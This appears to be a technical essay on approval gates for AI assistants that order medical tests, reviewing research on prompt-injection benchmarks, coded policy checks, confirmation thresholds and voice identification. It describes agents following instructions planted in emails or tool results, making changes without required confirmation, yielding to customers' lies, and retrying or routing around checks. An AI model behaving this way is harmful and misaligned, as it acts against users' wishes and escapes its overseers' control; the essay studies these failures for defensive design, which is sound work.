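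*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to extracting facts from the context and leaves the decision to fixed rules. The facts include where a detail came from, whether an earlier step left an approval pending, and whether the target matches the one the user intended. Ordinary code works out whatever it can, such as pending approvals. The model handles only facts that require understanding language, and it has to choose from a fixed set of values. The rules can then treat a test name the patient spoke differently from the same name in an email the assistant has just read.

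ActGov's rules limit each task to the tools it needs, ban some actions outright, and attach conditions to uncertain cases. A language model drafts the rules before deployment. A solver then checks whether any combination of facts would break a stated security requirement, and people review the result.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. With DeepSeek-v4-pro as the agent, ActGov reduced the attack success rate from 8.6% to 0.7%, but it also reduced the agent's success rate on tasks without attacks from 76.7% to 60.0%. When Zhang and colleagues used rules developed on a different benchmark, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the tasks without attacks. A clinic that borrowed its rules from a billing line might similarly block most legitimate orders.

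The solver is guaranteed to apply the rules correctly, but the facts it receives may be wrong. If the model mistakenly records that the patient named the test, the solver will apply the rules to that false information.

### Harmless steps with a risky result

Any of these methods can fail if it judges one request at a time. Suppose a caller changes the postal address on a patient's account, orders a home test kit, and asks for the result by post. A clinic might reasonably allow each request on its own, but if the caller is the patient's abusive ex-partner, the three together send the patient's health information to the wrong address.

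Petracca, Grossklags and colleagues (2018), in *Regulating Access to System Sensors in Cooperating Programs*, studied a related problem on phones, where a voice assistant passes a request to other apps that already have their own permissions. For example, a user says "take a selfie", the assistant opens a camera app, and the app takes the picture but also records sound and location. The user had given permission for all of this, but not for a selfie. Their system, EnTrust, traces the path from the spoken command through each app to the sensor, and prompts the user to approve the whole path the first time it occurs.

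In a laboratory study of 44 people, half used Android's normal permissions, which request approval once per app, and half used EnTrust. Among participants who had no warning about attacks, the selfie attack succeeded against 81% of those using normal permissions and 18% of those using EnTrust. Most of the difference arose because seven of the 11 unwarned people using normal permissions had already granted them and were not asked again. The groups were small, but the difference is large. In a week-long trial with nine people, EnTrust needed three or four approvals per voice assistant instead of one.

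EnTrust follows a single command through several programs, so it wouldn't catch the caller with the new address. The gate needs a record of the conversation to do that. ActGov's facts include the history of earlier steps, and Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of joined commands as one action. A clinic could more simply require fresh approval for anything sent to an address changed during the same call.

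### When a question is worth asking

Once software has recognised a risky request, it still has to decide whether a question to the speaker is worth the trouble. Four quantities matter:

- p is the chance that the software understood the request correctly.
- C is the cost of carrying out a wrong action.
- m is the share of errors that the question fails to catch.
- q is the cost of asking, including delay and annoyance.

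If the assistant acts without asking, the expected loss is (1 − p)C. If it asks, it pays q for certain, and some errors still get through, which adds (1 − p)mC. Asking is better when

q + (1 − p)mC < (1 − p)C

Subtracting (1 − p)mC from both sides shows that the assistant should ask when (1 − p)(1 − m)C, the expected loss that asking prevents, is greater than q.

Suppose the software assigns a 97% probability to having recognized the request correctly, and a confirmation question fails to catch 30% of errors. Let the penalty for asking be 0.5, in arbitrary units because only the relative sizes of penalties matter.

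| | Blood test | Song |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong action, C | 100 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss without asking, 0.03 × C | 3 | 0.015 |
| Loss prevented by asking, 0.03 × 0.7 × C | 2.1 | 0.0105 |
| Cost of asking, q | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ask? | Yes | No |

At this level of confidence, asking is worthwhile once the harm from a mistake exceeds about 24. For the blood test, the assistant could skip the question only if it were more than 99.3% sure. For the song, asking is not worthwhile at any level of confidence, because the question does as much harm as playing the wrong song.

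*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied this reasoning to LookOut, a program that read incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Each option had one value if the user wanted help and another if not. The program weighted these values by the probability of each case and chose the option with the highest total. This produces two probability thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower one, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The rule above corresponds to the upper threshold. It leaves out the option of doing nothing, which is sensible when the "request" was probably a remark to somebody else.

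Paek and Horvitz (2000) applied the idea to speech in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, weighing the burden of asking now against the burden of repairing a misunderstanding later. Their automated receptionist could ask "You want a shuttle, right?" or ignore words it had heard clearly if they weren't addressed to it.

Those early systems relied on people's stated preferences to judge how bad each outcome was. In *Making grounding decisions*, Skantze (2007) instead measured the extra syllables of conversation each outcome caused, using 16 people who asked a spoken guide for directions through a virtual city. Mishearing the destination added about 262 syllables, because the user might walk to the wrong place. By Skantze's figures, accepting a destination such as "an ATM" without checking minimises the expected extra syllables only when the system's confidence is above roughly 96%.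 Checking a minor detail, such as the number of storeys in a building, was never worthwhile.

Skantze also found that users failed to correct 82% of the guide's errors when it merely repeated what it had heard and moved on ("OK, a red building, can you see a tree?"). With m = 0.82, the value of checking the blood test falls from 2.1 to 0.54, barely above q. When the guide asked a direct question about something it had heard correctly, users failed to confirm it a third of the time, so q should also include the harm of turning away valid requests. Skantze attributes part of this to the guide's clipped, flat delivery, which left users unsure whether it was asking anything. Skantze warns that a speech recogniser's raw confidence score isn't a probability, so developers would have to calibrate it before using it as p.

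### What confidence cannot settle

The threshold rule deals only with misunderstandings, so it gives no reason to ask when the assistant is certain it understood the request (p = 1). But where the law requires an authorised person, that requirement applies however confident the assistant is and however little harm an error would do. The gate therefore has to check authority as a fixed condition before calculating whether a question is worthwhile.

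Asking the speaker to confirm a request doesn't help if they lack the authority to make it, so the "ask" outcome needs to specify whom to ask. Agentao passes every such question to the host application, which decides whom to ask. Zhang and colleagues gave ActGov's rule-writing model more specific instructions, which list "require approval" and "escalate" as separate outcomes. A medical gate could similarly ask the patient when the details are in doubt and send the order to an authorised person when the patient lacks authority. The COVID-19 request may well need both steps, preferably starting with the patient so that the clinician doesn't receive a misheard order.

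### Asking too often

Evidence from Claude Code suggests that people would stop paying attention if developers avoided this calculation by having the assistant ask for approval every time. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August, put the figure at 97%.

Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which a research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, whereas Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

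Many users also turn the permission prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in the bypass mode. Anthropic was defending a decision to replace these prompts with its own classifier. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so real users may be more careful. Even so, the result fits Metere's argument that people under load approve everything by reflex. Doctors have a similar problem with alerts in health records.

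The threshold rule has a weakness, because it treats each question as if it were the only one. If people catch 13.6% of errors, m is about 0.86, and asking about the blood test prevents a loss of only 0.41, which is less than the loss from asking. At the early rate of 17% the question is just worthwhile (0.51), and at the late rate of 5% it clearly isn't (0.15). Since people catch fewer errors later on, every unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective. A patient who orders one test a year is unlikely to get that tired, and knows which test they asked for better than a programmer knows an unfamiliar command. A clinician who approves orders all afternoon is more like the testers.

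Even if the result is low, the blood test order needs a better question or a different safeguard, because the expected loss without asking is still 3. The form of the question may also matter. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Plans probably need changing more often than single commands, which would explain some of the gap. Still, a patient who wants a test, a refill and an appointment may think more carefully about one summary of all three than about three separate requests for a "yes".

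## Wrapping a sensitive operation in code

Once an assistant identifies a request that needs approval, other software must hold the request until the approval arrives. Subirana and Levinson would use a decorator, a long-established programming pattern, to wrap the operation. The wrapper takes about a dozen lines of code. Most of the work is matching each approval to the right order and preventing other code from bypassing the wrapper.

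### The decorator pattern

Many programs consist largely of objects, which bundle data with operations that other code can call. An object's interface is the list of those operations, with the inputs they take and the results they return. Other code relies only on the interface, so a programmer can swap in a different object with the same interface without changing the rest of the program.

A decorator is an object that contains another object, has the same interface, and does something extra before or after passing a call to it. Suppose a program has an object with a "send" operation that sends text messages. To record every message, a programmer can write a second object whose "send" writes the message to a file and then calls the first object's "send". The rest of the program calls "send" as before.

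For a medical test, the inner object places the order and the wrapper checks for approval. The Python example below doesn't come from a real product. In it, "lab" stands for the laboratory's ordering system and "store" for a database of held requests.

```python
# Illustration only

class OrderTest:
    def run(self, request):
        return lab.place(request)                    # 1  send the order

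class NeedsApproval:
    def __init__(self, inner, store):
        self.inner = inner                           # 2  the operation to protect
        self.store = store                           # 3  the held requests

    def run(self, request):                          # 4  same interface as OrderTest
        held = self.store.find_or_add(request)       # 5  find the saved copy, or save one
        if self.store.use_approval(held):            # 6  true once, and only if approved
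            reply = self.inner.run(held.request)     # 7  pass the saved copy on
            self.store.mark_executed(held, reply)    # 8  record the lab's reply
        return self.store.status(held)               # 9  tell the assistant where it stands

order_test = NeedsApproval(OrderTest(), store)       # 10 the assistant gets only this
```

Suppose J. Smith asks for a COVID-19 test. The language model issues a tool call with the patient's name and the test, and the surrounding software turns it into `order_test.run(request)`.

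- Line 10 ran when the assistant started up. It put an OrderTest object inside a NeedsApproval object (lines 2 and 3) and named the result order_test. The call therefore goes to line 4 instead of line 1.
- Line 5 looks for a saved request with exactly these details. It finds none, so it saves a new one, and the database notifies a clinician.
- Line 6 looks for an unused approval. There isn't one yet, so the program skips lines 7 and 8.
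- Line 9 returns the status, and the assistant tells the patient that the test is awaiting approval.
- That afternoon a clinician approves the request, and the database software calls order_test.run again with the saved copy. This time line 6 uses up the approval, line 7 passes the request to OrderTest, line 1 sends the order, and line 8 records the laboratory's reply.

The notice that Subirana and Levinson propose corresponds to line 9, and they describe no equivalent of lines 5 to 8. With only a notice, the patient has to find a clinician, get permission and ask again.

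A working gate has to save the request so that it remains available after the phone call ends, because the clinician may not answer for hours. It also needs another way to reach the patient afterwards, such as a text message.

### The states of a held request

At any moment a held request is in one of six states, and the software should allow only certain moves between them.

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
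|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The assistant has filled in the details, but the patient hasn't confirmed them | Awaiting approval, refused, expired |
| Awaiting approval | The patient has confirmed, and an authorised person has yet to decide | Approved, refused, expired |
| Approved | An authorised person has agreed to this exact order | Executed, expired |
| Refused | The patient or the authorised person has said no | None |
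| Expired | Nobody acted in time | None |
| Executed | The laboratory's system has accepted the order | None |

A request marked "refused" or "expired" cannot move to "executed", so a patient whose request expires has to make a new one. The right time limit depends on the test. A COVID-19 test for a sore throat makes little sense two weeks later, but a routine cholesterol test can wait.

"Approved" and "executed" need to be separate states because the laboratory's system may be down when the clinician approves the order. Circumstances can also change after approval, so the software should repeat some checks just before it sends the order, for example to find out whether another clinic tested the patient that morning.

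#### Tying the approval to the details

An approval stored as "J. Smith may have a test" would let the model order any test for that patient. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) shows how such loose permissions go wrong. NOMOS turns a company's written policy into rules that ordinary code checks before each tool call. Yu and colleagues tested it partly on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants an attacker's instructions in material the agent reads.

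In one AgentDojo task, the user had asked the agent to send an email, and the planted text contained an instruction to add a hotel booking to the calendar. The rule for calendar entries checked only whether the user had asked for some change. The email request satisfied that rule, so the agent was able to add the booking to the calendar. In 8 of 288 attacked sessions in simulated banking, the planted text led the agent to pay somebody the account holder had paid before, because a similarly loose rule counted such payments as requested.

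A medical approval should therefore cover the patient's record number, the exact test, the type of sample, the laboratory and any delivery address. In the illustration, line 5 compares all the details, so a changed request counts as a new one. Line 7 then sends the saved copy that the clinician saw, not whatever the model supplied the second time.

With strict matching, even correcting a misspelt street would send the order back to the clinician. A clinic could avoid this by having the clinician approve the test and the patient approve the address.

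#### Repeated requests

A request should produce only one order, even if it is repeated. Patients repeat themselves when an assistant is slow to answer, callers ring back after a dropped line, and software resends a request when another system doesn't reply.

If the patient repeats the request, line 5 finds the saved one. Line 6 handles two copies of the program running at once, as long as the database lets only one of them use the approval. The hardest case is a connection that fails just after line 7 sends the order, because the clinic's software can't determine whether the laboratory received it. If every order carries a unique number, the software can look up that number in the laboratory's system before resending the order, and the laboratory can ignore a second order with the same number.

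Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule: each attempt to change something uses up the customer's confirmation, even if the attempt fails. In one simulated call, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently tried again. The gate blocked the second attempt, and the agent apologised and transferred the customer to a person. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent retrying on its own can drift away from what the customer agreed to. That is a danger if the model rewrites the request each time. But when the software resends a saved copy under the same number, the order can't change, and asking a busy clinician to approve it twice seems unnecessary.

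The matching in line 5 should also ignore old requests that have finished, because a patient who asks for another COVID-19 test ten days after the first probably wants a second test. If the second request comes after only an hour, the assistant can ask whether the patient wants another test or is checking on the earlier one.

#### What to log

A useful log has an entry for every change of state, with the time and the person or program responsible. For the COVID-19 request, it would include:

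- the transcript of the patient's words and the tool call that the model produced from them
- the rule that held the request back
- the details shown to the clinician, the decision, and how the software identified the clinician
- the order number and the laboratory's reply

The software should write a log entry before it sends the order and another when the reply arrives, so that a crash in between leaves a record of the attempt. It should log refusals as well as approvals, because otherwise nobody can count the legitimate requests that the gate turned away. The log contains health information, so it needs the same protection as the medical record.

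Each NOMOS rule includes the policy sentence it came from, and a blocked call returns both the rule's name and that sentence. Yu and colleagues could therefore attribute 61% of the 226 blocked airline calls to the rule requiring the customer's confirmation.

Old logs can also reveal bad rules before they do any harm. Yu and colleagues replayed new rules over recorded conversations in which an agent without a gate had succeeded. In a telecoms example, the policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the software had turned this into a ban on requesting payment for overdue bills. In the replay, the rule blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. A clinic could similarly test a new rule on last month's requests before switching it on.

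### Proxies, middleware and the order of wrappers

Textbooks describe a second pattern, the protection proxy, whose code can look identical to a decorator's. They differ mainly in purpose. A decorator adds behaviour to an object, and programmers often stack several of them, whereas a protection proxy stands in for an object to control who can use it. By these definitions, an approval gate is a protection proxy, although Subirana and Levinson call theirs a decorator. The name matters a little, because a programmer who thinks of the wrapper as an optional extra may see no harm in calling the inner object directly.

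Middleware is code that every request passes through before reaching any operation. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses middleware to intercept each tool call and run a series of checks, stopping the call at the first failure. This means a new tool is checked even if a programmer forgets to wrap it. But the middleware must interpret every tool's inputs, whereas a wrapper around OrderTest handles only test orders. A clinic could use both, with middleware to block unfamiliar tools and a wrapper to manage approvals for tests.

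When programmers stack wrappers, the outermost one runs first, so the order changes the result. Take a wrapper named Log that records each call it receives:

```python
Log(NeedsApproval(OrderTest(), store))   # records every request
NeedsApproval(Log(OrderTest()), store)   # records only approved orders
```

With the second arrangement, a clinic would have no record in that log of the requests that clinicians refused.

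A more dangerous mistake is to let the software change a request after the clinician has approved it. For example, a wrapper might convert "COVID-19 test" into a specific laboratory product. If it sits inside the approval wrapper, the clinician approves "COVID-19 test" and the software picks the product afterwards. Any wrapper that changes the request should therefore sit outside the approval wrapper, so that the clinician sees the changed request before approving it.

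A wrapper that retries failed orders belongs inside the gate, at least in this design. If it were outside, its second attempt would run line 6 again. The first attempt would already have used up the approval there, so the gate would block the retry, much as NOMOS blocked the repeated flight booking.

#### Going round the wrapper

The design depends on line 10, which gives the assistant only the wrapped version. Any code that runs OrderTest().run(request), or calls the laboratory's system directly, places an order without approval. This could easily happen by accident, for example if another team built an appointment feature that orders tests in the same visit and connected it straight to the laboratory. A general-purpose tool that can send any web request would also let the model reach the laboratory without using OrderTest.

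Python does little to stop other code in the same program from bypassing the gate by calling order_test.inner. A clinic gets better protection by running the gate as a separate program and giving only that program the password to the laboratory's system. Better still, the ordering system can reject any order without a valid approval, whichever program sends it.

A small experiment by Reddy and colleagues suggests that a separate gate adds little when the tools already enforce the rules. In a simulated shop whose tools rejected many forbidden changes, agents completed 40 of 64 attempts without extra checks and 37 with them. The difference could be due to chance, and the researchers attribute most of it to a bug in their checks.

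### When the check itself breaks

A gate that fails closed blocks the action when the check breaks, and one that fails open lets it through. The gate in the illustration fails closed because, if the database of held requests is down, line 5 produces an error and the program stops before line 7. A programmer trying to resolve complaints about failed orders could make the gate fail open by adding one instruction that calls the inner operation whenever the check produces an error.

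Reddy and colleagues chose to fail open, so that bugs in their checks wouldn't block legitimate changes. That is reasonable in an experiment on simulated airline bookings, but if an order legally requires a signature, failing open would let an unsigned order through during a database fault.

*Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which deliberately lets some actions through unchecked. If JevAct rejects a change, the agent can revise it, but after two revisions the software carries out the next proposal without checking it. This prevents endless loops, but it also means that an agent can get a rejected change carried out by continuing to propose it. A medical version would therefore have to hand the request to a person after two revisions.

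*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that fails closed. If the model can't produce a permitted action within a set number of tries, the software substitutes an error message that changes nothing.

The way a programmer words a rule can also cause failures. Yu and colleagues distinguish prohibitions, which block an action while some condition is true, from preconditions, which block it until a condition becomes true. "Block the order if the patient had this test in the past week" is a prohibition, so if the test history fails to load, the condition isn't true and the order goes through. "Allow the order only if the history shows no such test in the past week" is a precondition, so the order stays blocked if the history fails to load. NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for rules about confirmation and authorisation.

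A rule that prohibits an action can fail without any error message. In AgentDojo's simulated Slack workspace, an early set of NOMOS rules checked an input named "recipient", which several tools didn't have. The rules never blocked those tools, and attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 sessions. After Yu and colleagues corrected the rules, no attacks succeeded.

Failing closed can also hurt a patient who is struggling to breathe and hears only that the ordering system is unavailable. The assistant should block the order but still connect the patient to a person.

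### Telling the model to ask first

Instead of writing this code, a developer could put "always get approval before ordering a test" in the model's instructions. This takes almost no work and adapts to phrasing that no programmer foresaw. But the model may not follow the instruction, and researchers have measured how often this happens.

Most of the evidence comes from τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. In these benchmarks, a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop, and the agent has a written policy and tools that change a database. The airline's tools carry out any properly formatted call, even one the policy forbids, such as cancelling a ticket that doesn't qualify for cancellation. A medical ordering system that accepted any valid test code would have the same weakness. The benchmark conversations are in text, so they leave out the errors that speech adds.

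Under the airline policy, the agent must list the details of each change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Yu and colleagues gave this policy to Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model, and 66.3% of the changes it made broke at least one rule. The most common violation was making a change without the required confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the figure is still 36.8%.

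Larger models do better. Kamath and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7.0% of shop tasks and 30.0% of airline tasks, and GPT-5 did so in 8.1% and 28.7%. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more reliable. Reddy and colleagues tested the somewhat newer GPT-5.2, and their checks still blocked something in 43 of 250 airline conversations.

Violations are also hard to notice afterwards. In Reddy and colleagues' experiment, 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures on airline tasks left the database wrong without any tool reporting an error.

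Customers can also persuade a model to ignore its instructions. In one airline task, the customer lies about the booking to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with Reddy and colleagues' checks handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so in at most one of 16. The difference arose because the checks used the booking record rather than relying on the customer's account. Similarly, a patient who says "my doctor already approved it" may be telling the truth, but the gate should look for the approval in the clinic's system.

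NOMOS applies a similar rule to the agent. It collects facts only from tool results and the user's words, so the agent can't open the gate by claiming that somebody has approved. VAmoS Energy also enforced its access rules partly in code, and agents respected those rules on 99.0% of calls.

The instruction is still worth including, because the gate will block a model less often if it asks first. Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether more forceful instructions would have achieved some of the same improvement.

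### Four gates tested

Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks by hand, including one that decides whether a booking qualifies for cancellation. In NOMOS, a language model drafts rules from the written policy, and ordinary code removes or repairs the defective ones before the system goes live. JevAct combines coded checks with questions to a second model.

Agent-C enforces rules about the order of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening their account. Agent-C checks a tool call while the model is still writing it. If the call would break a rule, the software backs up and has the model write something else. Commercial models don't give outside software that much control, so with them it rejects the whole call and asks again. When a rule requires the customer's approval, the agent records the approval as a separate step, so Agent-C can block the change until that step has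 happened.

The table gives results before and after each gate. Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench and the others used τ²-bench.

| Study | Setting and model | Rule-breaking | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and colleagues | Airline, GPT-4o mini | – | 29.6% → 42.0% |
| Yu and colleagues | Airline, Gemma 4 26B | 66.3% → 2.6% of changes | 39.2% → 47.6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Shop, Gemma 4 26B | 30.8% → 6.9% of changes | 52.4% → 50.2% |
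| *Think Before You Act* | Airline, GPT-4.1 | – | 52.0% → 65.3% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0% → 0% of tasks | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Kamath and colleagues | Shop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0% → 0% of tasks | 76.5% → 80.5% |

The rows aren't comparable because the models and the ways of counting violations differ. Kamath and colleagues found zero violations because Agent-C is designed so that it can't issue a call that breaks one of its encoded rules, but it offers no protection if somebody encoded the policy wrongly. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of hand-written rules, which is a harder test. More than half of the remaining violations in the shop involved two policy requirements that NOMOS had failed to turn into rules.

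Blocking forbidden actions can help agents complete more tasks. In the airline setting, a forbidden change leaves the database wrong and so fails the task, whereas a blocked change gives the agent another chance. Reddy and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On the 26 tasks where a check blocked something, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, and on the other 24 the difference in success was small enough to be chance. The overall gain was almost identical when they repeated the experiment with three times as many runs. But in one task the agent kept running into the same block and failed all five attempts, so a gate needs to tell the agent what to do next.

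Violations fell partly because agents did less. With NOMOS, the airline agent made 116 changes instead of 353. But the shop agent made nearly as many as before (582, down from 611), and its violations still fell by more than three quarters.

JevAct's results vary by model. On the airline tasks, four of six models became more likely to succeed in all three runs, and two became less likely.

### Blocking legitimate requests

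Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked change with the correct solution to the task. Their cancellation check blocked 161 changes, all correctly, and accounted for almost all the improvement in task success. The baggage fee check blocked 42 changes, 40 of which were legitimate. Across all four checks, 60 of 302 blocks were wrong. A clinic that judged its own checks only by the overall success rate could keep one that mostly blocks legitimate requests.

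Automatically written rules have their own defects. In the shop, the policy said to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model drafting rules for NOMOS turned this into a ban on every tool until the customer was identified, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. NOMOS catches these deadlocks by checking whether a rule blocks the only tools that can satisfy it. When Yu and colleagues switched off all their checks on drafted rules, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules couldn't work.

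Misreadings of the policy are harder to catch. One NOMOS rule blocked all changes to basic-economy bookings, although the policy allowed cabin upgrades. Yu and colleagues checked NOMOS's refusals against their hand-written rules, which agreed with all 228 airline refusals but contained the same mistake. The error was found only when a separate language model reviewed a sample of the refusals against the full policy.

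NOMOS reduced task completion most in AgentDojo. Without attacks, the agent in the Slack workspace completed 90.5% of its tasks with no gate and 14.3% with NOMOS. The rules allowed the agent to act only on people, channels and web addresses that the user had named, but many ordinary tasks required it to find them by reading messages. In banking, where users mostly named the payee or had paid them before, task completion fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

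A rule that accepted only spoken test names would allow "Order me a COVID-19 test" but block "Order the test Dr Patel mentioned in her letter." If a clinician can review orders, the gate can be less strict and hold the second request for review instead of refusing it.

### Where written rules run out

Reddy and colleagues limit their method to rules that code can check using the database and the details of the call. They exclude policies that require legal interpretation, human judgement or resolving an ambiguity. A coded rule can check whether a patient had a COVID-19 test on Tuesday, but not whether "I should probably get tested" was a request.

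JevAct divides the work along these lines. Code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the records. A second model, Kev, reads the conversation and answers narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the customer really asked for a cancellation or only enquired about one. It returns a probability for each answer, and JevAct treats the answer as "no" only if Kev puts the chance of "yes" at 5% or less. *Think Before You Act* compares the parts on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent:

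| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Model's questions only | 57.1% |
| Coded checks only | 68.0% |
| Both | 72.0% |

The last two rows differ by two tasks in a single run of 50. Most of the benefit seems to come from the code. Making the agent reconsider every change once, without checking anything, didn't help GPT-4.1, but it helped gpt-oss-120b as much as the full gate did. For some agents, reconsidering may therefore matter more than the second model's opinion.

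A model can also replace the coded rules. Yu and colleagues tested this by having a language model read the whole conversation before every change. This version completed about as many tasks as NOMOS, but the average conversation took 37.1 seconds instead of 21.3. NOMOS makes each decision in a few millionths of a second, which is an advantage on the phone, where callers notice pauses. When the checker was a model running on the researchers' own computers, the share of tasks the agent completed in all five attempts was 16 percentage points lower than with NOMOS. A clinic that wants to keep patients' conversations on its own machines could face the same problem.

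Models also make mistakes about facts that code gets right. When Yu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check the verdicts of their hand-written rules, it disagreed on 77 of 159 changes. In 30 of these, the records showed that the model was wrong. For example, it judged that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation deadline. Another 43 disagreements were about how to interpret the policy, mostly whether one "yes" could cover several changes, and the model's reading of it was at least defensible.

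For a medical order, it makes sense to let a model stop a request but never release one. If the model flags that the patient may only have been thinking aloud, the assistant can ask whether they meant to order the test. Only an approval recorded in the database should release the order.

Even the combination misses many errors. The development data for JevAct included 101 incorrect changes, and 42 of them failed none of its questions, because the questions covered the company's policy, not what the customer wanted. A gate for medical tests could similarly allow an order that follows every clinic rule but is for a laboratory test when the patient wanted a home kit.

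## Checking who is speaking

A gate needs evidence that J. Smith is speaking before it can apply J. Smith's permissions. Software can identify a speaker by finding the best match among the people on file, or it can verify a claim such as "this is J. Smith". Neither method establishes what that person is authorised to do.

Asking for strong proof of identity every time would make an assistant tiresome, so developers can use step-up authentication, which requires further proof only when the speaker requests something sensitive. Amazon's *Apply for the Alexa Skill PIN Confirmation Developer Preview* (2020) describes a hypothetical grocery skill that asks for a PIN only before purchases above $100. A clinic's assistant could similarly tell anyone the opening hours, but ask for some proof before moving an appointment and stronger proof before requesting a test.

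### How voice matching works

A voice-matching system records a person for perhaps a minute and converts the recording into a list of numbers that describes the voice. When somebody speaks later, the system converts the new speech in the same way and calculates how similar the two lists are. The usual rule is to accept the speaker if the similarity is above a threshold and reject them if it is below, according to *SeniorTalk* (2025), which describes a dataset of conversations among very old Chinese speakers.

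The false acceptance rate is the share of other people's attempts that the system accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of genuine attempts that it rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false acceptance rate and increases the false rejection rate. Researchers often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal.

*HyVox* (Addy, Calle Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off between rejecting members and accepting outsiders in a low-power system for battery-run devices. With 20 people enrolled, which is closer to a small care home than a family, a threshold of 0.83 made both error rates 13.2%. A threshold of 0.78, which balanced the errors when only two people were enrolled, rejected 5.8% of members in the larger group but accepted 32.1% of outsiders. Each extra member gives an outsider another voice to resemble, so a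 threshold that suits a couple lets in more strangers when more people are enrolled.

For a family of four, HyVox had an equal error rate of 7.2%. The most accurate conventional network in the comparison had a rate of 0.9% but used about 7.6 times as much energy. Suppose the family makes 1,000 requests that need identification, and visitors make 100:

| | HyVox | Conventional network |
|---|---|---|
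| Family requests rejected | 72 | 9 |
| Visitors' requests accepted | 7 | 1 |
| Family requests matched to the wrong relative | 12 | 3 |

The last row comes from a separate test that always picked the closest match in the family, so some of those requests might also be among the rejected ones. Mistaking one family member for another is the most worrying error for a medical order, because the test could go into a brother's or mother's record with no outsider involved.

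Speaker recognition would probably be less accurate in real families. Addy and colleagues built their simulated households from recordings of unrelated people with the same accent reading aloud, and relatives often sound alike. Each decision also averaged three 3-second stretches of speech, which is more speech than a request like "Order me a COVID-19 test" provides. HyVox's equal error rate was 35.3% in a much harder test, with 20 people enrolled from a few seconds of interview speech and a decision after every three seconds.

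An equal error rate also doesn't show how a product would treat different groups. *InterBias-SV* (2026) points out that researchers calculate it at a different threshold for each condition, whereas a product normally has one threshold for everybody. Two groups with the same equal error rate could therefore have quite different false acceptance rates. A clinic choosing a system should ask for each group's false acceptance and false rejection rates at the threshold the clinic will use.

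### Children and changing voices

Voice matching works badly for young children. Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, tested a model trained on adults and found an equal error rate of 0.80% for adults, 6.15% for tenth-graders and 30.65% for kindergarten children. Further training on children's speech reduced the kindergarten rate to 8.90% but raised the adult rate to 7.01%. Zheng and colleagues got 8.90% for kindergarten children and 1.89% for adults by estimating whether the speaker was a child and weighting two models accordingly. They compared children with others in the same age group, so their figures suggest that a system could confuse siblings but don't show how often it would mistake a six-year-old for a parent.

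Children's voices also change as they grow. In *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (2025), the system that did best on recordings from different years had an equal error rate of 28.72%, compared with 13.8% on recordings from the same year. A family would have to keep re-recording a child's profile.

Somebody who wants a COVID-19 test may well be hoarse, and the system may not recognize their voice. It then needs to offer another way to prove identity, preferably one that doesn't require a long conversation.

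### What NIST says about voice

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the best-known rules on proving identity online. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) was still the current version in July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*. Private organisations can adopt the rules voluntarily.

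The NIST chapter *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* states, "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST allows other biometrics, such as fingerprints, but only together with a physical item such as a phone, and organisations must offer an alternative. Those systems must wrongly accept no more than one impostor in 10,000, in every demographic group, and should wrongly reject fewer than 5% of genuine attempts. The conventional network in the family example, at 0.9%, would accept 90 times as many outsiders as this limit permits. Raising its threshold would reduce that number but also reject more family members.

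The ban appears in a passage about detecting faked samples, which suggests it exists because people can imitate or replay a voice. AARP quotes Google's warning that "a similar voice or recording might be able to access your personal results".

The ban covers voice as proof of identity for an online account, so it doesn't stop an assistant from using voice matching to choose a playlist. For a medical order, a reasonable compromise is that a match can help the software guess whose account to open and a mismatch can prompt a question, but the patient still has to prove their identity without relying on voice.

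### PINs, phones and buttons

| Proof | What it shows | What it costs the user | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken PIN | The speaker knows a secret | Remembering it and saying it aloud | Shared rooms, where others hear it |
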